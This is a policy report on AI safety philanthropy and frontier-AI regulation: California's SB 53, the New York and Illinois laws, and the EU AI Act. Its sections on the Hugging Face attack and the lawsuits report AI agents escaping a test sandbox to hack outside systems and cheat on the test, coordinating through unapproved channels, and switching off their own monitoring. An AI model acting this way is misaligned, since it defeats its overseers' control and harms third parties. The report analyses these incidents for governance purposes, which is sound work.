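Donors have funded outside investigators, which companies cannot supply themselves. After OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face over several days in July 2026, OpenAI brought in two outside groups to investigate, including Redwood, which Coefficient funds. Redwood's chief scientist, Ryan Greenblatt, worked on the investigation. A research group needs years of steady funding before it has people who can do this at short notice. But OpenAI chose to invite the investigators, and donors cannot make a company open its records.

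### Donors whose wealth depends on AI

Moskovitz invested in Anthropic in 2021, and by November 2025 the stake was worth about $500 million. He and Tuna had moved it to a non-profit vehicle earlier that year to "dispel any perception of conflict of interest", Tuna said in Forbes India's *Change agents*. In October 2026 Coefficient said that it and the couple's foundation would by default keep no stake in the AI companies they invest in and give the shares to the Against Malaria Foundation.

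These steps remove the personal profit, but a non-profit that holds Anthropic shares still has more to give away when Anthropic does well. Redwood's work on the Hugging Face attack examined OpenAI, a rival of Anthropic in which the couple own no stake, so it did not threaten their holdings. An equally critical investigation of Anthropic would be a harder test of Redwood's and Coefficient's independence.

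The dependence is likely to grow. Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, expects wealth from AI to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy, according to *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026). He made that forecast before Anthropic went public in November, and he assumed that OpenAI would too. Anthropic's seven founders have pledged 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion at the offer price, and the company plans to put 5% of its own shares into a public benefit fund, according to WFTV's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. Many employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. Most of the $40 billion will probably go to causes other than AI safety, but even 5% of it would be $2 billion a year, more than all the donors in the table combined.

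Safety funding from AI companies and donors would shrink if the companies lost their value. For *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Chen (2026) asked advisers how likely the leading companies were to lose most of their value (perhaps 80%) within two years. One reported an estimate of 10% from Claude and would have guessed higher. Another suggested that a crash might not matter much, because safety funding is less valuable if AI has stalled. This is only partly reassuring, because existing models would remain after a crash, and companies short of cash might cut their safety teams just as donations fell.

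A few funders are independent of the large AI companies and of any single donor. Astralis takes no money from those companies or their employees, and it has more than a dozen donors, none of them dominant. But it expects to give a tenth as much as Coefficient in 2026.

### Too few people

The safety workforce grew by about 40% a year between 2022 and 2025, while donations are on course to more than triple in one year. If money arrives faster than new researchers, much of it may go into higher pay for the same people. Coefficient Giving encourages the groups it funds to offer larger salaries to compete for talent. Its grant to Resolution also put one of the field's best-known researchers, who until recently worked for the British government, in charge of a private organisation. Resolution may do better work than he could have done in government, but his move did not increase the number of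 experienced research leaders.

Coefficient also says there are more promising projects than people to work on them, and that its biggest constraint is its own staff's time. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruitment post, estimates that a new employee would direct more than $30 million in the first year, and possibly more than $100 million.

Large donors cannot find enough big projects they trust, while many small projects go unfunded. In 2026 grantmaking.ai, a new project within Manifund, received 581 applications for $1 million in grants. Its reviewers endorsed 91, but the money covered only 33 projects. More money would do the most good among small projects, if someone could check the applications cheaply.

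Funding can also increase the number of safety researchers, though slowly. BlueDot has made 95 grants, averaging about $59,000, to people moving into AI safety or biosecurity full-time. FAR.AI, a research non-profit, raised over $30 million in 2025, partly to grow from 15 researchers to more than 30, according to *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026). It also aims for three to five "major technical breakthroughs" by 2028. The hiring goal will be easy to verify, but FAR.AI will have considerable freedom to decide what counts as a breakthrough.

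### Research that also improves products

FAR.AI hopes its work will matter as much as reinforcement learning from human feedback did. In that method, people rate a model's answers and the developer trains the model to produce answers the raters prefer. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind developed it in 2017, partly to make AI systems do what people intend. It later helped turn a program that continued text into ChatGPT, and so did as much as any other technique to start the commercial race.

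Much safety research also makes models more useful, because customers want a model that follows instructions and doesn't deceive them. Some people conclude that safety researchers should avoid such work, but that would rule out methods like Anthropic's training on ethical advice, if they make Claude a better adviser. Companies also adopt a safety method more readily if it improves their product. A company has to be persuaded to use one that makes its product worse, and its rivals may refuse.

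For a donor, it matters more whether a company would have paid for the work anyway. After the Superalignment team closed, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said the company would put more weight on testing models in development than on theories about controlling future ones. Companies will probably pay for that testing because they need it to release a product, but they have much less reason to pay for an outside investigation of their mistakes.

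## State regulation: California's frontier AI law and its first year

Unlike donors, a state can legally require AI companies to publish some of their records, and California was the first American state to do so for frontier AI. Governor Gavin Newsom signed Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Goodwin (2025).

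SB 53 requires developers to write down how they limit catastrophic risk, publish most of what they write, follow it, and report certain accidents to the state. It sets no safety standard for models, and developers don't need permission to release them.

### Who has to comply, and with what

California's SB 53 defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model that took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations to train, according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws. Later rounds of training on the same model count towards the total. It would take 10,000 chips, each performing a thousand trillion operations a second, a little under four months to do 10^26 operations.

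Anyone who trains such a model, or starts to, is a frontier developer. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Most of the duties apply only to large frontier developers.

The duties all refer to catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human supervision; or escaping the control of its developer or user. A fall in a company's share price does not count as damage.

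Each large developer must publish a safety framework that covers ten topics, including how it decides that a model has dangerous abilities, which safeguards it then applies, how it uses outside assessors, and how it manages the risks of models that only its own staff use. The company must review the framework every year and publish a justification for any material change within 30 days. The law also requires the company to follow its framework.

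Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a model, giving basic facts such as the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them. Large developers must also summarize the risk assessments they carried out under their frameworks, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. The system card that most developers already publish with a new model can serve as the report. Developers may redact trade secrets and security details, but they must describe what they removed and keep the full version for five years.

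A company may use a powerful model internally for months before releasing it, and no transparency report is due in that time. Large developers therefore also send California's Office of Emergency Services, the state's disaster agency, confidential summaries of their assessments of risk from internal use. They do this every three months or on another reasonable schedule they propose.

Any frontier developer must report a critical safety incident to the same office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours.

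The Act also protects whistleblowers, but only employees whose job includes dealing with the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not punish them for reporting a concern about catastrophic risk or a breach of the Act to the attorney general, a federal authority or a manager, or use a contract to prevent such reports. If an employee sues and shows that a report contributed to the punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same anyway. Large developers must also run an internal channel for anonymous reports and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

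Only the attorney general can sue a large developer, for up to $1 million per violation, depending on its severity. That maximum is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company just over the revenue threshold, and a far smaller share for the biggest developers. Developers below the threshold still have to report incidents and publish basic facts about their models, but they do not face these fines.

### What the legislature took out

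SB 53 succeeded a stricter bill, SB 1047, which the legislature passed in 2024. SB 1047 would have covered models that cost at least $100 million in computing power to train. Developers of those models would have had to set up safety governance before training began, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Newsom vetoed the bill and convened a group of experts, who in June 2025 recommended transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protection as near-term priorities, according to AI Safety Newsletter's *California's SB-53 Passes the Legislature*.

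SB 53 put those recommendations into law, but only after lawmakers had narrowed it to answer its opponents. The committee listed the changes in *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025):

| | Earlier version of SB 53 | The Act |
|---|---|---|
| Independent audits | Every year from 2030 | None |
| Maximum fine | $10 million | $1 million |
| Revenue of a large developer | Over $100 million | Over $500 million |
| Assessments of risk from internal use | Public | Confidential summaries to the state |
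| Whistleblower protection | Employees and contractors | Employees only |
| Critical safety incidents | Some categories did not require actual harm | Those categories require actual harm |
| False statements about risk | Banned | Banned, unless reasonable and in good faith |

The most important loss was the annual audit, in which an outside auditor would have checked whether a company was following its own safety rules. The committee had set the requirement to start in 2030 to give the new AI auditing industry time to grow, so it would not have taken effect yet.

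Anthropic supported the bill, while two business associations, the Chamber of Progress and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group, opposed it. OpenAI (2025) wrote to Newsom in August 2025, asking California to treat a developer as compliant if it had signed the European Union's code of practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency. The letter did not name SB 53, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI pide reforzar vigilancia de modelos avanzados*. The Act allows something much narrower: the Office of Emergency Services may accept federal incident-reporting rules in place of the state's if they are at least about as strict.

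### "Trust but verify"

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, sets out the reasoning behind the law. It describes an evidence dilemma in which AI changes so quickly that a legislature that acts early may lock in rules that don't work, while one that waits may leave people exposed to serious harm. SB 53 is meant to ease the dilemma by producing evidence. The state trusts companies to design their own precautions, because they have most of the expertise, but requires them to disclose what they did. Government bodies then check these disclosures.

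This is a reasonable way to begin, because a legislature writing detailed technical rules in early 2025 would have been guessing about models that did not exist. But the Act covers what it entrusts to companies in far more detail than how the state checks their work. The company writes the framework, assesses the risk, summarises its own assessment and decides whether an accident is serious enough to report. The Act gives the Office of Emergency Services no power to inspect a model or question staff. If a company leaves something out, the state can learn of it only from a whistleblower, a member of the public, or an investigation by the attorney general under other laws.

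Ziosi and colleagues accept part of this criticism. They write that California needs to strengthen its capacity to evaluate models and ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. Some of the people involved have since taken jobs with companies the law regulates or with the state government. One writer is now at Anthropic, another works for the Office of Emergency Services, and a member of the advisory group has joined OpenAI.

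### What companies published, and the complaints about OpenAI

It is hard to say how much the Act changed what companies publish. The legislature noted that the major developers were already publishing safety frameworks voluntarily, though not all did so consistently or in enough detail. The Act made publication mandatory. A better test of its effect is whether companies now follow their published frameworks, and the best-documented dispute about that concerns OpenAI.

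The Midas Project, a watchdog group, has accused OpenAI of breaking the law at least three times in 2026. One accusation came in February, days after OpenAI released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. Sam Altman had said the model was the first to reach the "high" level for cybersecurity in the company's Preparedness Framework, its internal system for rating risks. OpenAI told Fortune (2026) that it was "confident in our compliance with frontier safety laws, including SB 53".

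The September accusation is easier to check, because it concerns a specific promise. In May OpenAI had published a second document, the Frontier Governance Framework, in which it undertook to assess each new model for four kinds of risk: cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Each model would get a level from one to three in each category, which would determine the safeguards. According to Capital's *OpenAI, acuzată că a încălcat de mai multe ori legea AI*, the Midas Project found no levels in the system cards for the next three major releases, which were a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, GPT-5.6 itself in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) emphasised that the gap includes the assessments for loss of control.

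OpenAI replied that it does comply. It had rated these models under the older Preparedness Framework and gave Astra the highest cybersecurity rating, "critical", which means the model can carry out advanced cyberattacks by itself. OpenAI says that the Preparedness Framework is still the basis of how it handles the gravest risks, and that the May document explains how those practices correspond to regulators' requirements.

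The dispute therefore depends on which document SB 53 obliges OpenAI to follow as its framework. If it is the May one, the Midas Project has a strong case, because a large developer must both comply with its framework and summarise the assessments it made under it. If it is the older one, OpenAI may have met its duty, though it would then be odd to have published a document for regulators that promises ratings and not produce them. The Midas Project also points out that the Preparedness Framework has no separate category for loss of control, so OpenAI's ratings under it cannot replace the missing loss-of-control rating.

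No court has considered the question, and only the attorney general can sue over it. If a judge found one violation for each of the three releases, OpenAI would owe at most $3 million.

Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, argues that companies are free to set their own rules but must follow them once they have. This is the Act's main strength, but it also gives companies a reason to make vague promises. Critics could check OpenAI's conduct against its promises because it had committed to numbered levels in four named categories. If a company promised only to consider all relevant risks carefully, it would be almost impossible to show that it had broken its promise. The Act limits this problem a little by requiring companies to explain publicly any material change to their frameworks, but a company can still start with a vague one.

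### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well some of its models could hack, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a prototype it did not plan to release. AI agents running on these models escaped their sandbox, a computing environment cut off from the internet, and broke into Hugging Face's systems to look for information that would let them cheat on the test, according to Diario TI. California later alleged that about 700 agents took part over two and a half days, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026).

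Hugging Face detected the activity on its systems and stopped it. OpenAI has said it did not know it had lost control of the agents until Hugging Face told it days later. The company disclosed the attack on 21 July, later called it a "warning shot", and paused some of its work on frontier models while it tightened its test environments and monitoring.

Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, called the attack "very weird and unprecedented" in an interview quoted in CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. A model had carried out a cyberattack without human supervision and had escaped its developer's control, which are two of the three kinds of behaviour in California's definition of catastrophic risk.

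### Did OpenAI have to report it?

The Act recognises four kinds of critical safety incident, and the July attack clearly falls outside three of them. Two require death or bodily injury, resulting either from theft of or tampering with a frontier model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) or from a loss of control. The accounts of the attack mention no deaths or injuries. The third is harm from a catastrophic risk that has come true, which on a natural reading means more than 50 people killed or seriously injured or more than $1 billion in damage. Nothing suggests losses near that scale.

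The remaining category covers a model that uses deception against its developer to get around controls or monitoring, even if no one is harmed. The behaviour must occur outside a test designed to bring it out, and it must show that catastrophic risk has materially increased.

Some of this fits. The agents got around OpenAI's controls. They did so during a test, but OpenAI had designed it to measure hacking, not to tempt the agents to escape, so the exception for tests probably would not help the company. OpenAI would also struggle to argue that the risk had not increased, because it described the attack as evidence that capable agents can now "work around technical controls" and "collaborate through unapproved channels", in a statement quoted in Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026).

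The agents' behavior may not have counted as "deceptive". An agent can exploit a gap in its restrictions without deceiving anyone. Using channels that OpenAI had not approved comes closer to deception, since it may have kept the monitors from seeing what the agents were doing. But a company's lawyer could argue that the agents were pursuing a high score and not trying to mislead anyone. On the public facts, OpenAI could probably have decided that it had no duty to report the most serious loss of control then known to the public.

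A later disclosure fits the definition better. In early October, OpenAI reported that agents it was using internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and switch monitoring off, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). This happened in ordinary use, and the agents acted against the monitoring itself. Whether it meets the definition would still depend on how they did it and how much danger it showed.

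Lawmakers narrowed the definition by limiting some categories to events that cause harm. The argument for the change is that a company running thousands of experiments would otherwise flood a small state office with trivial reports. The July attack shows the drawback, because a warning is most useful before anyone is hurt. Outsiders cannot check whether OpenAI reported the attack, since the Act exempts incident reports from California's public records law.

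Even without a duty to report, SB 53 applied to how OpenAI ran the test. A large developer's framework must cover the risk that its models evade oversight during internal use, and the developer must follow that framework. On 22 August OpenAI asked California to make the rules stricter, with explicit duties to monitor models during training and evaluation and to maintain cybersecurity throughout development. Those duties would have covered the July test directly. A year earlier, in its letter to Newsom, the company had argued against a patchwork of state rules.

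### California's lawsuit

On 16 November 2026 the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court. He makes two claims.

The first falls under California's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. In its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the California Attorney General's Office alleges that OpenAI told the public it tested its models under strict control and constant oversight, when it had removed safeguards from experimental models and, in the weeks before the attack, missed signs that agents were escaping. The state also alleges that OpenAI broke its internal policies.

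The second claim is public nuisance, an old legal category for conduct that endangers or disturbs a community or a large number of people. The state argues that the possible harm to businesses, public institutions and internet users outweighs any value in testing dangerous models carelessly.

Bonta wants court orders that would change how OpenAI works, the return of money it gained through unfair competition, and the surrender of profits from the alleged misconduct. He also wants each of the two named defendants, the company and the OpenAI Foundation, to pay a penalty of $2,500 per violation.

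OpenAI told the attorney general that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. That is more than OpenAI had disclosed publicly or outside researchers had found, according to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). The company itself counted these cases as losses of control, and not all of them were cyberattacks. Some may have been minor, but the state says it cannot tell, because OpenAI answered its subpoenas mostly with already public material and a few dozen redacted messages.

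California's complaint is the first big legal action over a frontier AI accident in the state, and its title page cites only the Unfair Competition Law and the nuisance statute, both much older than frontier AI. Neither the title page nor the opening summary mentions SB 53. The state could still use a breach of SB 53 to support its first claim, because a business practice can be "unlawful" under the Unfair Competition Law if it breaks another statute.

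Both of the state's main factual allegations resemble offences in SB 53. The Act bans materially misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, and it penalises large developers that ignore their own frameworks. Bonta's office has not explained why it relied on older laws instead, but there are practical reasons. Under SB 53 the state would have to connect each false statement or broken rule to catastrophic risk, which the Act sets at a threshold of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage, while the older laws cover ordinary harm. The enforcement section of SB 53 also provides only for fines, and Bonta seems mainly to want a court order.

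If a court treated each of 80 losses of control as one violation, SB 53 would allow much larger fines than the older law. Fines under the older law would total $400,000, at $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants, while fines under SB 53 could reach $80 million if all 80 also broke that Act. But the total under the older law could be far higher, because a court might count every misled customer as a separate violation.

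OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told NPR that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" for a problem that every major AI lab has found. He said the company had made an extensive effort to understand and fix the problem and would keep working with the attorney general. As of mid-November, no court had ruled on any of the allegations.

There is something to the complaint about being singled out. Anthropic and Meta have also said that their AI systems hacked into places where they should not have been. Four non-profit groups, including the consumer organisation Public Citizen, sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX together that same month. Because only the attorney general can seek fines under SB 53, they too relied on the Unfair Competition Law. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) lists agents that got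 into an Australian government health database, sent false information to the Philadelphia police and got past a paywall to see vote counts in Georgia. The last two were Anthropic's. (The European Commission has also questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about such incidents, according to The Next Web.)

If every leading company has had such accidents, a judge may hesitate to call OpenAI's testing unusually careless. But other companies' accidents would not rebut the allegation that OpenAI misled people about its precautions, which depends on what OpenAI told them.

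### New York and Illinois

Two other states have passed laws modelled partly on SB 53. New York's RAISE Act (unrelated to the nonprofit RAISE US) also applies to developers with more than $500 million in revenue, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois's SB 315 is the first state law to require independent audits of large frontier developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Congress has several frontier AI bills pending but has passed none.

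| Law | In force from | Independent audits | Where it stands out |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | January 2026 | None | First of the three; incident reports within 15 days, fines up to $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | January 2027 | None | Incident reports within 72 hours, fines up to $1 million for a first violation |
| Illinois SB 315 | January 2027 | Every year from 2028 | First state audit requirement |

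Illinois will thus have the audits that California dropped, starting in 2028, two years earlier than California had planned. The same few companies operate in all three states, so an audit done for Illinois will examine practices that also affect Californians. Illinois's experience may also show whether California's lawmakers were right in 2025 to doubt that there would be enough competent auditors before 2030.

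Incident reports will be hard to compare across the states. A company that has 72 hours to report will know less about what happened than one that has 15 days, and the states define incidents differently. If New York receives more reports than California, that may reflect its definition more than its companies' behaviour.

### The first incident report

From 1 January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must report every year on the critical safety incidents it has reviewed. The reports will contain anonymised totals and leave out anything that would endanger trade secrets, a developer's cybersecurity or public safety.

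The total number of incidents the state reports is the first figure to check, because it can be compared with the more than 80 losses of control that OpenAI alone has admitted. If the state reports two or three incidents from all developers, either the definition excludes nearly everything that went wrong in 2026 or companies are not reporting what they should. A total in the dozens would mean that companies have interpreted the deception category broadly, and that the Act works better as an early-warning system than the July attack suggests.

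A breakdown of incidents would be more useful than a total. Reports to the office must state whether an incident involved internal use of a model, so the state could show what share of incidents happen before release, when the public sees least. The need for anonymity will limit how much detail it can publish. Because so few companies are over the threshold, a detailed description of an incident could easily identify the developer, and officials may publish very little as a result.

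The Act also requires the Department of Technology to recommend changes to the law by 1 January 2027 and every year after that. Its review must cover the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. It does not have to cover the definition of a critical safety incident, so lawmakers who want future attacks like the Hugging Face one to trigger a report will have to take up that definition themselves.

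## The European Union's rules for general-purpose AI models

The European Union's AI Act gives regulators more power than they have in California, which relies mostly on what AI companies choose to tell it. EU regulators can demand a developer's documents, test its models and ask it to withdraw a model from sale. The Act came into force on 1 August 2024. Much of it deals with particular uses of AI, such as sorting job applicants, but one chapter covers general-purpose models. Developers have had to follow that chapter since 2 August 2025, although the European Commission, the EU's executive, could not enforce it until 2 August 2026.

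### Which models the rules cover

Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 arithmetic operations and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. Training a model with a billion parameters (its adjustable numbers), which is small by current standards, takes roughly that many operations. The rules don't cover a model that can only transcribe speech, however much computing its training took.

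Stricter duties apply to models with "systemic risk", a risk specific to the most advanced models that could seriously affect the EU market, public health, safety or fundamental rights. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations carries such risk. California's threshold is ten times higher. The EU threshold does not depend on revenue, so a start-up that trains one very large model faces the same kinds of duties as Google.

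The Commission concedes that computing power is an "imperfect proxy" for what a model can do, and the Act allows exceptions to its computing threshold. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will, and can then argue that its model is less capable than the most advanced ones. The Commission can also classify a model below the threshold as posing a systemic risk if it is as capable as those models.

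Most businesses that adapt someone else's model take on none of these duties. A business becomes responsible only if its adaptation uses more than a third of the computing power that went into the original, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*.

### What developers must do

Every developer of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation for regulators, give companies that build on the model the information they need, have a policy for obeying copyright law, and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of free, open-source models are exempt from the documentation requirements but must still have a copyright policy and publish the summary.

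For a model with systemic risk, open-source or not, the developer has four more duties:

- evaluate the model with up-to-date methods, including deliberate attempts to make it misbehave
- assess and reduce systemic risks at the level of the whole EU
- track serious incidents and report them "without undue delay"
- protect the model and the hardware it runs on against theft and misuse

California requires a large developer to follow a safety plan that it wrote itself. The EU requires developers to reduce the risk, and the Commission can decide that a company followed its own plan and still did too little. That makes the EU law harder to satisfy with a vague plan, but it also requires the regulator to make a difficult technical judgement, because there is no agreed measure of how much risk is too much.

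### The Code of Practice

Independent experts wrote a Code of Practice to make these duties more concrete, and the Commission published it on 10 July 2025. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. It requires a developer to assess risk throughout a model's life and to continue developing, selling or using the model only if it finds the risk acceptable. The dangers it lists include a model's ability to automate AI research, because such a model could help build more powerful successors.

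Signing the Code is voluntary. A company that doesn't sign has the same legal duties, but must persuade the Commission that it is meeting them in some other way. According to *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026), signatories can expect fewer and less detailed information requests. The Commission must also take Code commitments into account when it sets a fine. In the first year, it treated signatories as acting in good faith even if they had not yet done everything they had promised.

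About 26 companies signed the code in the first weeks, including Amazon, Google, IBM, Microsoft, OpenAI and the French developer Mistral, as Kroet (2025) reported. Anthropic signed too. Elon Musk's xAI accepted only the safety and security chapter, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. It must therefore show by other means that it meets the transparency and copyright rules. The Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba do not appear on the Commission's list of signatories.

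Meta refused to sign the Code of Practice. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said that the Code created legal uncertainty for developers and that some of its measures went "far beyond the scope of the AI Act", according to Euronews' *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice* (2025). Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that the US government accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign. Lighter supervision for signatories puts pressure on other companies to sign, but Meta's refusal shows that a large company can resist it.

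### The AI Office and its powers

The AI Office, a department of the Commission, supervises the developers. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that the Office had 145 staff in July 2026, including 34 in regulation and compliance and 38 in AI safety. Britain's AI Security Institute has more than 100 technical staff, although it does not enforce a law like the AI Act. The Commission has asked for 38 more posts in the EU's 2027 budget. A panel of 60 independent scientists advises the Office, and people who work with AI developers can report violations to it in confidence.

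The Office can start by requesting documents and information. If the answers are inadequate, or the scientific panel raises an alarm about a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and it can require access to the source code. Under *Article 93* of the AI Act, the Commission can then ask the developer to comply with its duties, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Office may negotiate with the developer before any such request, and the Commission can make any commitments the developer offers legally binding, as competition authorities often do to settle cases.

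The European Commission can fine a developer that breaks the rules, ignores a request or denies access up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to the Commission's *Article 101*. For companies with a turnover below €500 million, the limit is therefore €15 million. Christoph calculates that 3% would be more than €9 billion for Alphabet, compared with California's maximum of $1 million per violation. The Commission must let a company respond to its preliminary findings before fining it, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

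Barry Scannell, a lawyer who sits on Ireland's AI advisory council, told MLex (2026) that the Office cannot restrict models on the European market and that fines are the most it can impose. Article 93 contradicts him on the first point, but it lets the Commission "request" a recall, and the penalty for refusing is a fine, so a rich company could in principle pay and carry on. Scannell also points out that a restriction may achieve little if people can still get the model online. A company can switch off a service that runs on its own computers but can't recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded.

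### Enforcement so far

In its first year the AI Office worked mainly through what it calls technical compliance dialogues, and it still prefers to start with them. Regulators had to ask for access to models. In May 2026 OpenAI offered the Commission access to GPT-5.5 Cyber, a model with strong hacking skills, but Anthropic had made no such offer for a similar model, Mythos, after four or five meetings, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*. According to IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*, a Commission spokesperson said that from August the Commission would ensure it had access to Mythos if needed.

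The EU's cybersecurity agency was testing Anthropic's Mythos by September, five months after the company announced it. The agency got access to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra within about a week of its release, according to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*. The new powers may have led Anthropic to provide access sooner, but they were not the only cause, because the company had agreed to it in principle in June.

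The Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. One set asked developers of some of the most advanced models about security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release. The Commission has not named the recipients. The other set went to more than 30 companies that had neither published a summary of their training data nor taken part in informal talks, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*.

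In July, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and attacked Hugging Face. Anthropic then disclosed that Claude had got into the systems of three organisations during hacking tests, after a testing partner, Irregular, mistakenly left it connected to the real internet. According to officials cited in The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*, both companies told the Commission before they told the public. This is only modest evidence that companies take the duty to report seriously, because a company about to publish bad news has other reasons to warn its regulator.

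In October the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information about the attacks. It asked how many incidents there had been, whether any had affected European organisations, and how the companies had changed their risk assessments. The replies arrived on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic*. On 4 December Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or possibly in January. Its sources were anonymous, and a Commission spokesperson confirmed only that officials were studying the replies. The Commission has fined neither company.

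California sued OpenAI eight days before the replies reached Brussels, but it relied on long-established laws, while the Commission's powers were four months old. The Commission also has to consider the reaction of President Trump, who accused the EU of "robbing" American companies after it fined Google €890 million under a competition law. The EU's Digital Services Act, a law on online platforms, is a useful precedent. The Commission opened a case against X within months of the Act taking effect for large platforms, but fined nobody in the first year.

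### Does the Act cover tests before release?

OpenAI's strongest defence may be that the Act did not apply. Article 2(8) excludes "any research, testing or development activity" on a model before a company places it on the market or puts it into service, but this exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions. According to Recital 25, lawmakers wanted to respect freedom of science and avoid hampering research. But they seem to have had in mind tests that stay in the laboratory, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face acted outside it.

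The Commission's two statements on whether the rules cover testing do not fit together well. In September it told MLex that internal use of a model, including the tests at OpenAI and Anthropic, might count as placing it on the market, and that it would judge each incident separately. In October, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, a Commission official said that the rules do not apply during testing but do apply once a model escapes and affects the EU market, as in the Hugging Face case.

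The October reading is sensible. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, told MLex that the Act cannot leave a "regulatory black hole" around an experimental agent that is active in the real world. But a company places a product on the market by offering it to someone, and OpenAI did not offer anyone the agent that attacked Hugging Face. A court might decide that the lawmakers left a gap. Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, said that it would need updating if the exemption turned out to be that broad, and that judging incidents case by case did not give companies legal certainty.

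The Commission may have a better argument that does not depend on the escape. A developer's duty to assess risk covers a model's whole life, which in the Commission's view starts with the first large training run, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #27*. If a company sells a model in the EU, the Commission can ask whether its risk assessment covered dangerous tests during development. That would work for GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models in the July attack, if OpenAI sold it in Europe, but not for the prototype that also took part, which OpenAI never planned to release. The Code of Practice, which OpenAI signed, also covers development before release.

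Companies also use unreleased models for their own work. *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025), a legal memo for the AI testing group Apollo Research, argues that the exemption usually ends when a company starts using a system internally, unless the system's only purpose is scientific research. The Act defines putting a system into service to include supplying it "for own use in the Union". It also covers foreign developers if people in the EU use their systems' output, which could include a developer's own European staff.

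Pistillo calls the question open, and it is harder for general-purpose models. These definitions concern AI systems, meaning finished products, whereas the article that sets the Act's scope mentions models only when a company places them on the market. The Commission's guidelines help by counting a model as on the market if a company uses it internally for something essential to a service it sells. Even if Pistillo is right, his argument would probably not cover the July attack, because he thinks tests before internal use are exempt. It applies better to the incident OpenAI later disclosed, in which agents doing its everyday work had switched off their own monitoring, provided that incident had a link to the EU.

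OpenAI could raise two further objections about the July attack. The first is that Hugging Face's platform is American, so the Commission needs to show an effect in Europe, which is presumably why it asked about European victims. A later case, in which OpenAI's models attacked a German website, would make this easier. The second is that the attack came before 2 August, when the Commission gained the power to fine, although the duties were already in force.

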